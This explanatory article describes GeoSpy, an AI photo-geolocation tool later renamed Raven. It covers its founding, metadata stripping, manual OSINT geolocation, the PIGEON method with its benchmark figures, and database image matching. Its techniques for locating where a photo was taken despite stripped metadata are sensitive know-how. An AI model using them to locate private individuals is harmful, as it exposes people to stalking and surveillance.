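# GeoSpy, the AI photo-geolocation tool that became Raven

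## What GeoSpy was and where it came from

GeoSpy was an AI tool for image geolocation, which means using what a photo shows to work out where it was taken. Graylark Technologies, a small Boston company, put it online at the end of 2023. A user uploaded a picture and received a location within seconds, even if the file contained no coordinates. For about a year, anyone could use it for free. Graylark then shut down the public version, turned to police and government customers, and renamed the product Raven in April 2026.

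The technology news site 404 Media tried a free account in January 2025, and FlowingData's *Geolocating photos automatically* (2025) reproduces two of the results. One test image showed a man harassing a woman in a Waymo, a driverless taxi. GeoSpy correctly placed it in San Francisco, and its short explanation mentioned the Soma Park Inn sign, the architecture and the street signs. The other image was grainy security footage of the killing of Brian Thompson, a health-insurance executive, and GeoSpy identified the location only as probably New York City. Anyone with a search engine could have looked up the hotel sign, but the tool also used much weaker clues. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* lists vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings, and Digital Camera World's *This CSI-like AI tool can pinpoint the location of a photo* adds the colours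 of a city's fire hydrants.

### Metadata, and what stripping it leaves behind

Phones and cameras write metadata into photo files, mostly in a standard format named Exif: the date and time, the device, the exposure settings and often GPS coordinates. Consumer Reports' *How a Photo's Hidden 'Exif' Data Exposes Your Personal Information* describes a black-and-white portrait of a boy at bat, posted on the photo site Flickr with no caption and hardly any visual clue to where it was taken. The Exif data dated the picture to 7:15 p.m. on 6 June 2018, identified the phone as an iPhone X, and led to a baseball diamond behind a church in a small Ohio town.

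Many platforms therefore remove the metadata before they show a photo to other people, often to protect the photographer's privacy. Around the end of 2019, Consumer Reports found that Craigslist, Facebook, Imgur, Instagram, Twitter and WhatsApp did this. Flickr kept the data by default, and photos sent by email or text message usually kept it too. Members of the photo-metadata standards body IPTC tested about a dozen services in spring 2019 by uploading an image with known values and then saving it from the site. In IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), Unsplash and Pexels stripped everything, while Google Photos and Flickr let users download the original file. IPTC opposes stripping because the same block of data can carry the creator's name and the copyright notice. Platforms still receive the metadata they strip, and a Facebook representative told Consumer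 Reports that the company collects and processes Exif data.

Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, warns that anyone can easily alter a photo's metadata, and that people sometimes do so to mislead. It advises checking GPS coordinates against the picture itself, maps and street views.

Removing the location tags from a photo doesn't change the picture, so a shop front, ridge line or road marking in the frame can still be used to work out where it was taken. A few days before GeoSpy appeared, Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts*, that people had been able to protect themselves by removing location tags, but that this might no longer work. Removing tags had never stopped a patient and skilled person from locating a photo,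 but the amount of work involved had protected most people.

### Geolocation by hand

Bellingcat's *Searching the Earth* (2015) defines geolocation as comparing the landmarks and features in a photo or video with other images, often satellite images, to confirm where the camera was. Bellingcat, an investigative group, did much to popularise the practice, which is a staple of open-source intelligence (OSINT), or investigation using publicly available material. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, recalls in *Building expertise through UGC verification* that he learned it in 2011 from a video of a tank passing a mosque, supposedly in the Libyan town of Tiji. Satellite imagery showed one major road through the town with one mosque on it, and the positions of the minaret, dome and nearby wall matched the video. He had no such landmark for another town, Brega, so he sketched the pattern of streets that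 a group of fighters walked along and searched the satellite image for it. He also used shadows to spot small objects such as streetlights, and once he knew a camera's position, he could work out the time of day from the direction of the shadows.

OSINT Curious' *Ten Minute Tip* (2021) divides photo geolocation into extracting, researching and verifying, using a photo of roadworks as an example. The investigator first lists twenty things visible in the image, including blurry ones at the edge. These include a fish-and-chip shop called Halls, a road sign to Masham, the street name Market Place, the number 42A and several signs with the word "Bedale". The investigator researches permanent features first, because roadworks and traffic can date a picture but seldom show where it was taken. A map search finds a small English town called Bedale, an arboretum named on one of the signs is nearby,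 and the street name and number narrow the search to one spot. The investigator then opens Google Street View there and compares the buildings, business names and street layout with the photo. Even without the road sign, a search for the chip shop's half-legible name returns a handful of matches, the first of which is correct.

How long this takes to learn depends on what counts as learning it. 404 Media says that the skills of a dedicated OSINT professional "can take years to build up". Higgins is more encouraging and says people tend to learn quickly by doing it. There is some evidence on beginners:

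- Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, trained 30 students over one semester in a range of OSINT tasks and had them assist five professional investigators. The professionals found the sessions productive. The evaluation was qualitative, however, and the students worked under expert direction, so it does not show that they could match an expert alone.
- Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, gave 60 people on a university campus two minutes per Street View scene and a search engine. With ordinary web search the median score was 4,712 out of 5,000 but the mean only 3,189, which suggests that many guesses landed close to the spot and a good number missed badly.
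- In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players pin Street View scenes on a world map, had average errors of between 1,720 and 3,751 km.

The participants in the last two studies could also move around the scene, which an investigator with a single photo cannot do. The method can be taught in a short tutorial. Practice seems to matter most when a picture has no text to search for and the investigator has to know what a certain kind of kerb or tree suggests about the location.

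Even skilled people can locate only so many photos by hand. Volunteers at PhotoMappers, a project that maps disaster photos for emergency managers, work from roads, signs, buildings, vegetation and terrain, and a separate team checks the results. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, they located 457 images in three days. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, call this kind of manual processing a bottleneck because far more pictures come in than people can handle.

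### The founding

In 2023, Daniel Heinen, later Graylark's chief executive, was an AI research engineer at a defence contractor outside Boston, where he worked mostly on drones. In *Why America's Heroes Deserve the Most Advanced AI* (2025), a post on GeoSpy's website, he describes three brothers building a cybersecurity product named Darkpages in a one-bedroom apartment. He came across a paper on photo geolocation by chance, built his own version in a few days, and showed it to friends, who were not particularly impressed. One of his brothers suggested posting it on Reddit. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) quotes the resulting post, which described a tool that needed "no exif or metadata".

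Heinen's post does not name the paper. Bee Maps' *Places & Faces*, an interview published by a company that supplies Graylark with street imagery, says the inspiration was PIGEON, a system that three Stanford graduate students began as a class project and trained on Street View images to guess locations anywhere on Earth. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) published their code but withheld the trained model because of the risk of misuse. Heinen released his version directly to the public. SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?* dates the launch to Christmas Eve, five days after NPR's report on PIGEON.

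Heinen says GeoSpy reached a million users within three months and peaked at two million, who ran about 120,000 searches a day. Bee Maps reports more than half a million monthly active users. These figures come from the company or a business partner, and there is no outside count. Heinen recalls that the growth brought a first big cloud-computing bill of four times his rent, which he could pay only because a business customer had signed a contract the week before. Within two weeks of the launch, he had turned down an offer to buy the company.

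### The versions

The free GeoSpy, which Graylark later called GeoSpy Plus, estimated a photo's approximate location from general visual clues. GeoSpy (2025) put its accuracy at 1 to 25 km. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that the results usually didn't identify the street but narrowed the search area to a few square miles. Superbolt, which the company announced in November 2024, searched for the exact location by comparing a photo with a database of street-level images with known coordinates. GeoSpy Pro, the paid product, combined the two. The company restricted Pro to law enforcement and other government agencies, investigators, journalists and business customers, according to its website as quoted in The Star's *This AI tool claims to be able to geolocate any photo* (2025).

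Graylark calls the two techniques geoestimation and geomatching. An investigator with no idea where a photo was taken would start with geoestimation to get a likely city or region, then run geomatching there if the database covered the area.

### Measuring a guess, and comparing two pictures

Researchers test geolocation systems on photos with known coordinates. They measure how far each guess falls from the true location and report the share of guesses within a given radius. Five radii have become customary. The right-hand column below gives the scores Haas and colleagues report for PIGEON on 5,000 Street View locations.

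| Radius | Usual name | Ground inside the circle | PIGEON's share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | about 3 km² | 5.4% |
| 25 km | city | about 2,000 km² | 40.4% |
| 200 km | region | about 126,000 km² | 78.3% |
| 750 km | country | about 1.8 million km² | 94.5% |
| 2,500 km | continent | about 19 million km² | 98.6% |

The level names are approximate. A guess 700 km away counts as correct at "country" level even if it lies across a border, and PIGEON named the right country for 92.0% of the locations, slightly below its score at 750 km. The one-kilometre radius for "street" level can cover a whole city neighbourhood. Scores also depend heavily on the test photos. *PlaNet* (2016), an earlier system from Google, placed 3.6% of 2.3 million Flickr photos within the street radius and 48.0% within the continent radius, but holiday snapshots and pet portraits are harder to place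 than views along a road, so comparing its scores with PIGEON's does not directly measure progress. Many papers also report the median error, the distance within which half the guesses fall, which was 44 km for PIGEON.

The rest of the subject also depends on the embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image. A neural network produces the list and is trained to give similar images similar lists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brick façade gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the same façade from across the street (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a desert road (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The straight-line distance between the two façades is about 0.14, and between the first façade and the desert road about 1.17, so a computer can tell which pictures are similar without comparing them pixel by pixel. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers but are still far smaller than the photos, so searching millions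 of them is practical. GeoSpy's *Superbolt* (2024) presents compact embeddings as the core of the matching system.

### Timeline

- July 2023: the Stanford students release the PIGEON paper.
- 24 December 2023: Heinen posts GeoSpy on Reddit.
- Early 2024: the free tool passes a million users, by the company's count.
- October 2024: an official in the Robbery-Homicide division of the Los Angeles police asks Graylark for a single licence, according to emails in 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*.
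- 3 November 2024: Graylark announces Superbolt.
- January 2025: Graylark closes public access after 404 Media asks for comment.
- April 2026: GeoSpy becomes Raven, with what Graylark (2026) describes as the same model and the same team.

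## Estimating a region from visual clues

GeoSpy's website describes geoestimation as using software to estimate a picture's latitude and longitude from details such as architecture and vegetation. Developers need a large set of images from all over the world with known coordinates, and they try to keep the average error low. The claimed accuracy was 1 to 25 km, but Graylark recommended using the estimate as a starting point and said investigators would usually need more research to get a location they could act on.

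PIGEON is the best-documented system of this kind, and it inspired Heinen's first version of GeoSpy. GeoSpy clearly worked differently in some respects and may have in others.

### What Graylark has disclosed about GeoSpy

Graylark's website and technical documentation do not describe the model's architecture. Bee Maps reports that Graylark trained on open collections of images with known locations from Flickr, the crowdsourced street-imagery service Mapillary and Bee Maps' own network of dashboard cameras. Other sources were too old or too expensive, or had licences that made them impractical for training AI.

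According to its documentation for programmers, GeoSpy took an image from a customer's software and returned a list of coordinates, five by default, each with a score for the similarity between the image's features and the predicted location. The scores ranked the guesses for one photo but could not be compared between photos, so a high score did not by itself mean a guess was reliable. An experimental setting spread the guesses more widely when a picture was ambiguous. *GeoSpy*, a page by the investigation software company Maltego, describes a version for investigators that returned the ten most likely locations for an outdoor photo and had its strongest coverage in the United States.

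A similarity score suggests that GeoSpy compared the photo's embedding with stored embeddings of images or places. Bee Maps also says the early tool compared a photo with publicly available imagery. PIGEON first assigns probabilities to areas of the Earth and compares embeddings only at the end.

The free tool also gave written reasons, such as the hotel sign in the San Francisco result that FlowingData quotes, whereas PIGEON outputs only coordinates. A vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, could have written these reasons, but it is unclear whether GeoSpy used one. Heinen told Silverman that geolocating with a large language model is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". GeoSpy's *LGM vs LLM* (2026) calls the product a "Large Geospatial Model" and says it learns from photos, scans and three-dimensional data, but includes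 no architecture or test results.

### Dividing the Earth into geocells

Earlier researchers found that the obvious approach, training a neural network to output a latitude and a longitude, worked poorly. One difficulty arises when a photo fits more than one place. If a photo of a fjord could equally well come from Norway, at about 60° north and 10° east, or from New Zealand, at about 42° south and 172° east, a network that minimises its average error in latitude and longitude may output the midpoint, which is in the Bay of Bengal.

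PlaNet, Google's 2016 system, avoided this by dividing the Earth into areas, now usually called geocells, and training a network to choose among them. The network can then give Norway and New Zealand half the probability each. Most later systems kept this approach, and many used a grid of rectangular geocells. Haas and colleagues built PIGEON's geocells from administrative areas instead, because they considered the edges of such rectangles arbitrary. Road markings and street signs change at national borders, and many borders follow rivers or mountain ranges, where the landscape changes too.

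The procedure starts with small units, roughly counties or districts, and merges neighbours until each geocell contains a minimum number of training locations. It avoids merging across provincial boundaries where possible and never merges across a national border. In a big city, a single district may contain far too many training images, so a clustering algorithm finds groups of images around popular places. The procedure then splits the district and assigns each group the area nearest to it.

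PIGEON used 2,203 geocells for 100,000 training locations, or about 45 locations per geocell. If the geocells covered all land outside Antarctica, they would average about 61,000 km², slightly smaller than Latvia. They are much smaller in cities and larger in empty regions. Smaller geocells would allow more precise answers, but the network would have more options to choose from and fewer examples of each.

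### Further training on captions

PIGEON starts from CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns both images and text into embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. The resulting image embeddings already contain a good deal of information about buildings, plants and weather.

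Haas and colleagues continued this training with captions they generated from the coordinates and other data attached to each image. A typical caption began "A photo I took in the region of Gauteng in South Africa". Further sentences gave the climate zone, the compass direction of the camera, the month and which side of the road people drive on. They included the month because a network trained only on pictures and places may come to associate snow with polar latitudes, even though it also snows in Chicago in January.

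Street View images contain a lot of this information. With additional outputs, the network picked the correct climate zone out of 28 for 75% of the test locations and the correct month for 45%. Its estimates of average temperature were off by about 1.3 °C.

After the caption training, the researchers froze the image part of CLIP and added a single layer that converts an embedding into a probability for each geocell. PIGEON uses four photos taken from one spot, facing in four directions, and averages their embeddings before applying this layer.

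### Labels that take distance into account

In ordinary classification the correct answer has the label 1 and every other answer has the label 0. For geolocation this throws away useful information, because a guess in the next county counts as just as wrong as a guess on another continent. Haas and colleagues replaced the zeros with weights that decline with distance:

y = exp(−(d_i − d_true) / τ)

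Here d_i is the distance from the photo's true location to the centre of geocell i, and d_true is the distance from the true location to the centre of the geocell that contains it. Both are distances over the Earth's surface. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 75 km, determines how quickly the weight falls.

The two distances are equal for the correct geocell, so its weight is exp(0) = 1. A geocell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets exp(−1), or about 0.37, and one 150 km farther away gets exp(−2), or about 0.14. At 750 km farther, the weight is about 0.00005, so geocells in distant countries get practically no weight.

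The weight can also exceed 1. If a photo was taken near the edge of a large rural geocell, 100 km from that geocell's centre but only 60 km from the centre of the neighbouring one, the neighbour's weight is exp(40/75), or about 1.7. This makes sense because a guess at the neighbour's centre would be closer to the right place.

During training, the network adjusts its probabilities to reduce a penalty, the sum over all geocells of −y × log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to a geocell. For example, suppose there are three geocells: the correct one, a neighbour whose centre is 75 km farther away, and one on another continent. Two versions of a network both give the correct geocell a probability of 0.5. One gives the neighbour 0.4 and the distant geocell 0.1, and the other does the reverse. With ordinary labels, the penalty is 0.69 for both. With the smoothed labels, it is 1.03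 for the version that favours the neighbour and 1.54 for the other. Training with smoothed labels therefore pushes the network towards wrong guesses that are closer to the correct geocell.

This method favours getting the region right over picking out one geocell with confidence. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so the network learns to leave some probability on the surrounding geocells even when a photo's location is unmistakable. With weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, for example, the best probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

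### From a geocell to coordinates

Once the network has chosen a geocell, the simplest estimate is the cell's centre, which can be far from the camera. *GeoMetric* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a correct geocell leaves an error on the order of the cell's radius, and *DualGeo* (2026) adds that the error is large when the true location is near the boundary.

PIGEON therefore runs a second search among its training images. The researchers had grouped the training locations in each geocell into clusters and averaged the embeddings in each cluster. For a new photo, the system finds the cluster whose average is closest to the photo's embedding, then returns the coordinates of the training location in that cluster whose embedding is closest to the photo's.

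The search covers the five most probable geocells. For each one, PIGEON converts the closeness of the best match into a second probability and multiplies it by the geocell's original probability. In an invented example, geocell A starts at 0.40 and geocell B at 0.35, but B contains a much better visual match, so A's second probability is 0.3 and B's is 0.5. The products are 0.12 for A and 0.175 for B, so PIGEON chooses B. A close match can therefore correct the first step when it ranks the wrong geocell slightly ahead of the right one.

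PIGEON's method is a small-scale version of what Superbolt does with a dense database of one city. PIGEON stores only 100,000 locations for the whole world, and every answer it gives is one of them.

### Results on Street View and against human players

Haas and colleagues sampled the 100,000 training locations at random from GeoGuessr and kept the 5,000 test locations out of training. On the test locations, PIGEON usually identified the right country but seldom guessed within 1 km of the correct spot.

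PIGEON's mean error was 252 km, far above its median of 44 km. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a paper on a newer geolocation method, explains that a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean, while the median describes the typical case. About 72 of PIGEON's 5,000 guesses missed by more than 2,500 km. An investigator with one guess for a photo cannot tell from these averages whether that guess is good or very bad.

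The researchers also entered PIGEON in live GeoGuessr games. In 458 matches against opponents who did not know they were playing a computer, it made smaller errors than players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. It then won all six games against Trevor Rainbolt, whom Haas and colleagues describe as one of the world's foremost professional players. The human players in the blind matches had an advantage, because they could move around the scene for at least 15 seconds while PIGEON used four still images. Memorised locations can explain little of its success, since only 1.8% of the places in those matches were within 100 metres of a training location.

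Still, GeoGuessr tests a different skill from finding an address. The researchers worked out that a guess on the world map earns roughly 5,000 × exp(−x/1,492.7) points, where x is the error in kilometres. A guess 1 km off earns 4,997 points and one 25 km off earns 4,917, a difference of less than 2%, while a guess 1,000 km off loses almost half the points. Players can therefore reach the top by nearly always finding the right region, even if they never find the right street. PIGEON averaged 4,525 points in the 5,000-location test, the score for a single guess 149 km off.

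General AI models have since become capable geolocators too, but they still trail the best players on some tests. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), none of 23 models working as agents matched the human experts on rounds from GeoGuessr competitions. The experts averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of about 70 km, counting the better of two players' guesses in each round. But 45.7% of the models' attempts scored zero, many because the agent used up its 40 steps without answering. The gap therefore reflects how well the agents managed the task as well as how well they could recognise places.

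### Which components mattered

To find out what each part of PIGEON contributed, Haas and colleagues removed the parts one after another and repeated the test on the same 5,000 locations. The table starts with the simplest system and adds the parts back one at a time.

| System | Correct country | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a geocell classifier, one photo | 72.1% | 148 km | 24.1% | 1.3% |
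| Add distance-smoothed labels | 74.7% | 131 km | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| Use four photos instead of one | 87.6% | 61 km | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| Adjust CLIP's last layer and add climate and other prediction tasks | 88.0% | 61 km | 33.2% | 1.2% |
| Replace rectangular geocells with administrative ones | 89.4% | 56 km | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Add caption training | 91.1% | 50 km | 35.0% | 1.3% |
| Add the search among training images | 91.8% | 45 km | 39.9% | 4.8% |
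| Freeze CLIP's last layer (final PIGEON) | 92.0% | 44 km | 40.4% | 5.4% |

Using four photos brought by far the biggest improvement, more than halving the median error. The gain came mainly from the extra clues in a full panorama rather than from better modelling, so PIGEON's headline figures are too optimistic as a guide to a tool like GeoSpy, whose users normally uploaded one picture.

The smoothed labels reduced the mean error by 113 km and the median by 17 km, but 18 fewer of the 5,000 guesses fell within 1 km. One would expect this from labels that favour nearby mistakes over exact choices, although the small drop in guesses within 1 km could partly be chance.

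Searching among training images, by contrast, barely changed the share of correct countries but raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%. Most of PIGEON's street-level successes thus depend on comparing the photo with stored images rather than on the choice of geocell alone.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers removed parts of the system, so the table doesn't reliably rank the parts by importance. For example, caption training lowers the median error by about 6 km in the table, but in a separate test with the rest of the final system in place, it lowered the error from 57.8 km to 44.4 km. Captions that mentioned only the place lowered it to 49.4 km, and adding sentences about climate, season, direction and traffic lowered it by another 5 km.

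### PIGEOTTO and ordinary photos

Street View images are unusually uniform because they come from similar cameras on public roads, mostly in daylight. Haas and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, to locate photos of any kind from a single image. It uses almost the same method as PIGEON but was trained on about 4.2 million Flickr photos and 340,000 landmark pictures from Wikipedia, with no Street View images. PIGEOTTO is probably a better guide than PIGEON to what the free GeoSpy could do, because it takes one photo and was trained partly on Flickr images.

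The researchers tested PIGEOTTO on five established collections.

| Test collection | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS (237 photos, mainly landmarks) | 71 km | 14.8% | 40.9% | 82.3% |
| IM2GPS3k (a larger, more general set) | 147 km | 11.3% | 36.7% | 72.4% |
| YFCC4k (Flickr photos) | 383 km | 10.4% | 23.7% | 62.2% |
| YFCC26k (Flickr photos) | 333 km | 10.5% | 25.8% | 63.2% |
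| GWS15k (Street View images) | 415 km | 0.7% | 9.2% | 65.7% |

These were strong results in 2023. On GWS15k, the best earlier system had placed 26.9% of the images within 750 km. But on each of the five collections, fewer than half of PIGEOTTO's guesses landed within 25 km, the upper end of the range Graylark gave for GeoSpy.

The last row also shows that the method performs differently in familiar and unfamiliar places. Between 58% and 77% of the locations in the first four collections are less than 100 metres from a training photo, compared with 8% in GWS15k. PIGEOTTO found the right part of the world about as often on GWS15k as on the two Flickr sets, but its share of guesses within 1 km fell to almost zero. Knowledge of what a region looks like seems to carry over to new places, while street-level accuracy mostly requires a training photo taken nearby. The comparison is imperfect because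 GWS15k also consists of road scenes, while PIGEOTTO's training photos were mainly snapshots and landmarks.

Results for individual photos are just as uneven. PIGEOTTO placed a photo of the Capilano Suspension Bridge near Vancouver within about a kilometre of its true location. It placed a close-up of some leaves within 671 km, which is impressive for such a photo but of little use to an investigator. It confused the wine regions of Victoria in Australia and Marlborough in New Zealand, and it failed on photos with very few clues, such as those of a water bottle or a buoy at sea. PIGEON's predictions were least certain for tunnels, forests, open water, dark scenes, indoor spaces and football stadiums.

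Brumfiel tested the program for NPR with five of his own travel photos, none of which had been online. It placed a San Francisco street within a few blocks and a Yellowstone campsite within about 35 miles. It placed a photo from the Front Range in Wyoming more than a hundred miles away in Colorado, and it misidentified the Snake River Canyon in Idaho as the Kawarau Gorge in New Zealand. Five photos are too few to judge the program's general accuracy, but the misses are typical because in both cases it chose a landscape that looks like the one in the picture.

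### Why the method rarely gives an address

Most clues that geoestimation uses are shared by large areas. Driving on the left, a certain style of road marking and a type of eucalyptus tree can together rule out most of the world, but thousands of streets have all three. Haas and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most influenced PIGEON's network, and in their two examples these included vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs. Professional GeoGuessr players look for the same features to find the country or region.

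More training does not help a model distinguish two streets that look identical. Graylark names telling apart two similar suburban streets as one of the hard problems for its model. Famous buildings can also mislead a model. Cui and colleagues show three towers with nearly the same silhouette, one in Paris and the others in Hangzhou and Shenzhen. A network that relies on appearance gives all three similar embeddings, so it may place a photo of one of the Chinese copies in France.

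PIGEON is also limited because it can only return the coordinates of a training location. In the live games, even the best choice among these locations would have been within 100 metres of the target in just 1.8% of cases. Getting around this for every street on Earth would require an enormous number of stored images, which is why Graylark's matching system works with one city or region at a time.

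City photos are easier to locate than countryside photos because cities contain more clues and have more training images. PIGEON's median error was below 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of its test locations. That is often enough to identify the city, but a circle with a 10 km radius covers about 314 km², which in a city can contain hundreds of thousands of homes.

Newer systems have improved mainly by relying more on stored images. Cui and colleagues' system compares a photo with 4.1 million pictures whose locations are known, then has a general AI model choose coordinates from the ten best matches. On IM2GPS3k, it placed 17.1% of photos within 1 km, compared with PIGEOTTO's 11.3%, while the share within 750 km hardly changed, from 72.4% to 73.7%. On YFCC4k, the share within 1 km rose from 10.4% to 27.3%. Without any matches, the AI model did as well as the image search alone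 at the continental scale but was only about half as accurate within 1 km.

General models are also much better at identifying the country than the street. *ERGeoBench* (2026) tested nine of them, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. The highest scores were 99.0% for the country and 8.8% for the street. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones are now available, but the difference is too large to be peculiar to one system.

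An approximate area can still help investigators who have other information to combine it with. In GeoSpy's account, police in the Midwest were looking for a human trafficking victim who had appeared in an Instagram live stream from a moving car. Heinen writes that GeoSpy estimated an area from a cropped image of the car's back window. Local authorities in that area then picked up the car on their licence-plate readers, which led to the victim's rescue. The story comes from the company and gives no names or dates, but it is plausible that the photo narrowed the search to an area and the plate readers then found the car.

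## Matching a photo to a database of located images

Most of PIGEON's few street-level successes came from comparing the photo with stored images. Superbolt, Graylark's geomatching system, works entirely by such comparison. The technique, which researchers call visual place recognition, identifies the place in a photo from earlier images of that place. According to GeoSpy, Superbolt can often locate a photo to within metres, but only if its database contains a matching image.

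Graylark's announcement does not include the size of Superbolt's embeddings or any test results. However, university and industry researchers have published papers on several systems of the same kind, in which they explain the method in detail and measure how often it fails.

### How the search works

A matching system does most of its work before anyone uploads a photo. A neural network turns every reference image, a street-level picture with known coordinates, into an embedding, and the system stores the embedding together with the coordinates. When a user uploads a photo, the same network produces an embedding for it, and the system looks for the closest ones in the database. *Vision-Based Localization in Dense Urban Environments* (2026), a case study from a Chinese city, describes a typical version. In symbols, its rule is:

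predicted location = L_k, where k is the i that minimises dist(f(I_q), f(I_i))

Here I_q is the new photo, I_i is the i-th reference image, and L_i is its location. The function f is the neural network, and dist measures how far apart two embeddings are.

The database now holds the two invented embeddings from before, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for a brick façade and (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) for a desert road, each with its geographic coordinates. A new photo of the façade from across the street has the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.4). This is 0.14 from the façade's embedding and 1.03 from the road's, so the system returns the façade's geographic coordinates.

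The system therefore returns the position of the camera that took the matching reference image, which limits its precision. If a mapping car took a picture every 10 metres, someone who stood halfway between two of those points would get a location 5 metres off even from a perfect match. The recorded coordinates of the reference images also contain errors. GeoSpy's claim of accuracy "as close as 1 meter" describes only the best case. A system could get closer by calculating the camera's position from the geometry of the matched pictures, but the company doesn't mention doing this in its posts on Superbolt. Accuracy to within a few metres is usually enough to identify a building, and researchers commonly count a match within 25 metres as correct.

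### Training the network

GeoSpy says it trained Superbolt's network on 46 million street-level images from around the world and searches an even larger reference database. The network learns from the training images which differences between pictures matter, but a search can only find places covered by the reference images. To add a city, the company needs located images of it but may not have to retrain the network. Its claim that it can set up a database for nearly any major city is therefore plausible, as long as the images exist.

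Matching a photo to an address requires a different kind of embedding from estimating its region. A network that estimates regions can give two similar houses in the same suburb similar embeddings, but a matching network has to tell them apart and still recognise each one at dusk, in the rain or behind a parked van.

*MegaLoc* (Berton and Masone, 2025) describes how the researchers trained a network to do this. Each training step used four photos of each of 32 places from each of several image collections. Training penalized the network when it gave distant embeddings to photos of the same place or close embeddings to photos of different places. For San Francisco, the researchers drew on 41 million images from 12 years and chose groups that showed a place from several angles. From another collection, they picked places that looked alike but were far apart, so the network had to rely on the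 details that distinguished them.

GeoSpy says Superbolt's embeddings remain reliable despite changes in camera angle, lighting and weather, and even after a building is repainted or renovated. Bee Maps gives window shapes as an example of the small details the system uses. Window shapes are useful because repainting a house doesn't normally change them.

### Fitting a city into a few gigabytes

A single city may require millions of reference images. GeoSpy says it developed a fast way to process them that reduces potentially terabytes of pictures to a few gigabytes. This is possible if the system keeps only an embedding of each image. For example, 5 million images of 500 kilobytes each take up 2.5 terabytes, but a database of 256-byte embeddings for the same images would take up 1.28 gigabytes, plus a little for the coordinates. The 256 bytes are an assumption, since Graylark has not given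 its own figure.

Published embeddings are often much larger. The table applies three sizes to the same imaginary city.

| Embedding | Size per image | 5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 8,448 numbers at 4 bytes each, as in MegaLoc | 33.8 KB | 169 GB |
| 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each, as in a compressed version of the older NetVLAD | 8 KB | 41 GB |
| 2,048 numbers at 1 bit each | 256 bytes | 1.28 GB |

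The NetVLAD size comes from *ImLoc* (2026), a paper on locating cameras with stored images. Keeping only the sign of each number is one way to reach the size in the last row. In *TeTRA-VPR* (2025), Grainge, Milford and colleagues trained a network to produce sign-only embeddings for drones and mobile robots, which have little memory. A computer compares two of these embeddings by counting the positions where the signs differ, which is much faster than calculating with full numbers. For example, + + − + and + − − + differ in one position out of four.

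Rounding numbers this coarsely loses information, so Grainge and colleagues introduced the rounding gradually during training to let the network adapt. Their system, which also had compressed internal weights, was about as accurate as uncompressed networks of an older design. A matching system can therefore still be accurate with small embeddings, though Superbolt may have lost some accuracy by using them.

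The size of the database becomes a serious problem over larger areas. In *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level*, Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2025) worked with 150 million Street View images of Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. A leading matching system with MegaLoc-sized embeddings would have needed 5.1 terabytes for these images, more than the researchers could hold in memory. The same embeddings would take about 16 terabytes for 470 million images of ten western European countries, and the researchers judged ordinary matching infeasible at that scale.

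To solve this, they stored one summary for each patch of ground about 140 metres across. Each summary combined what the network had learned from street images of the patch with an aerial photograph. For the three countries, this reduced the database to 42 gigabytes and placed 60.3% of test images within 200 metres. The same network placed 64.0% when it searched the individual images, but the database then took up 1.3 terabytes. A larger network using the summaries reached 68.7% across all ten countries.

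GeoSpy says Superbolt can scale to billions of embeddings without losing accuracy. Storage is feasible, since a billion 256-byte embeddings take up 256 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. Accuracy is harder to maintain, because every additional street brings more buildings that resemble the one in the photo. Searching one city at a time excludes many of these similar buildings.

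### The reference images and their gaps

Reference images can come from Mapillary or from Hivemapper, the dashboard-camera network behind Bee Maps, according to GeoSpy. Graylark also trained on Flickr photos, but these cluster where people like to take pictures, so they are less suited to covering every street.

Matching a photo to a database requires a very dense collection of images. The San Francisco database that Berton and Masone searched contains 2.8 million images for 150 km², or nearly 19,000 per square kilometre. Shi and Windahl (2026) report in *Introducing Mapillary Global Street-level Imagery (beta)* that Mapillary offers more than 3 billion images worldwide. At the density of the San Francisco database, 3 billion images would cover about 160,000 km², which is the size of Tunisia and roughly 0.1% of the world's land. This helps explain why GeoSpy describes its databases as typically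 covering cities, counties or states.

The search cannot match a photo to a place that is not in the database. It will still find a closest embedding, because some stored image is always nearest. Unless the system rejects weak matches, the user gets a wrong address instead of an empty result.

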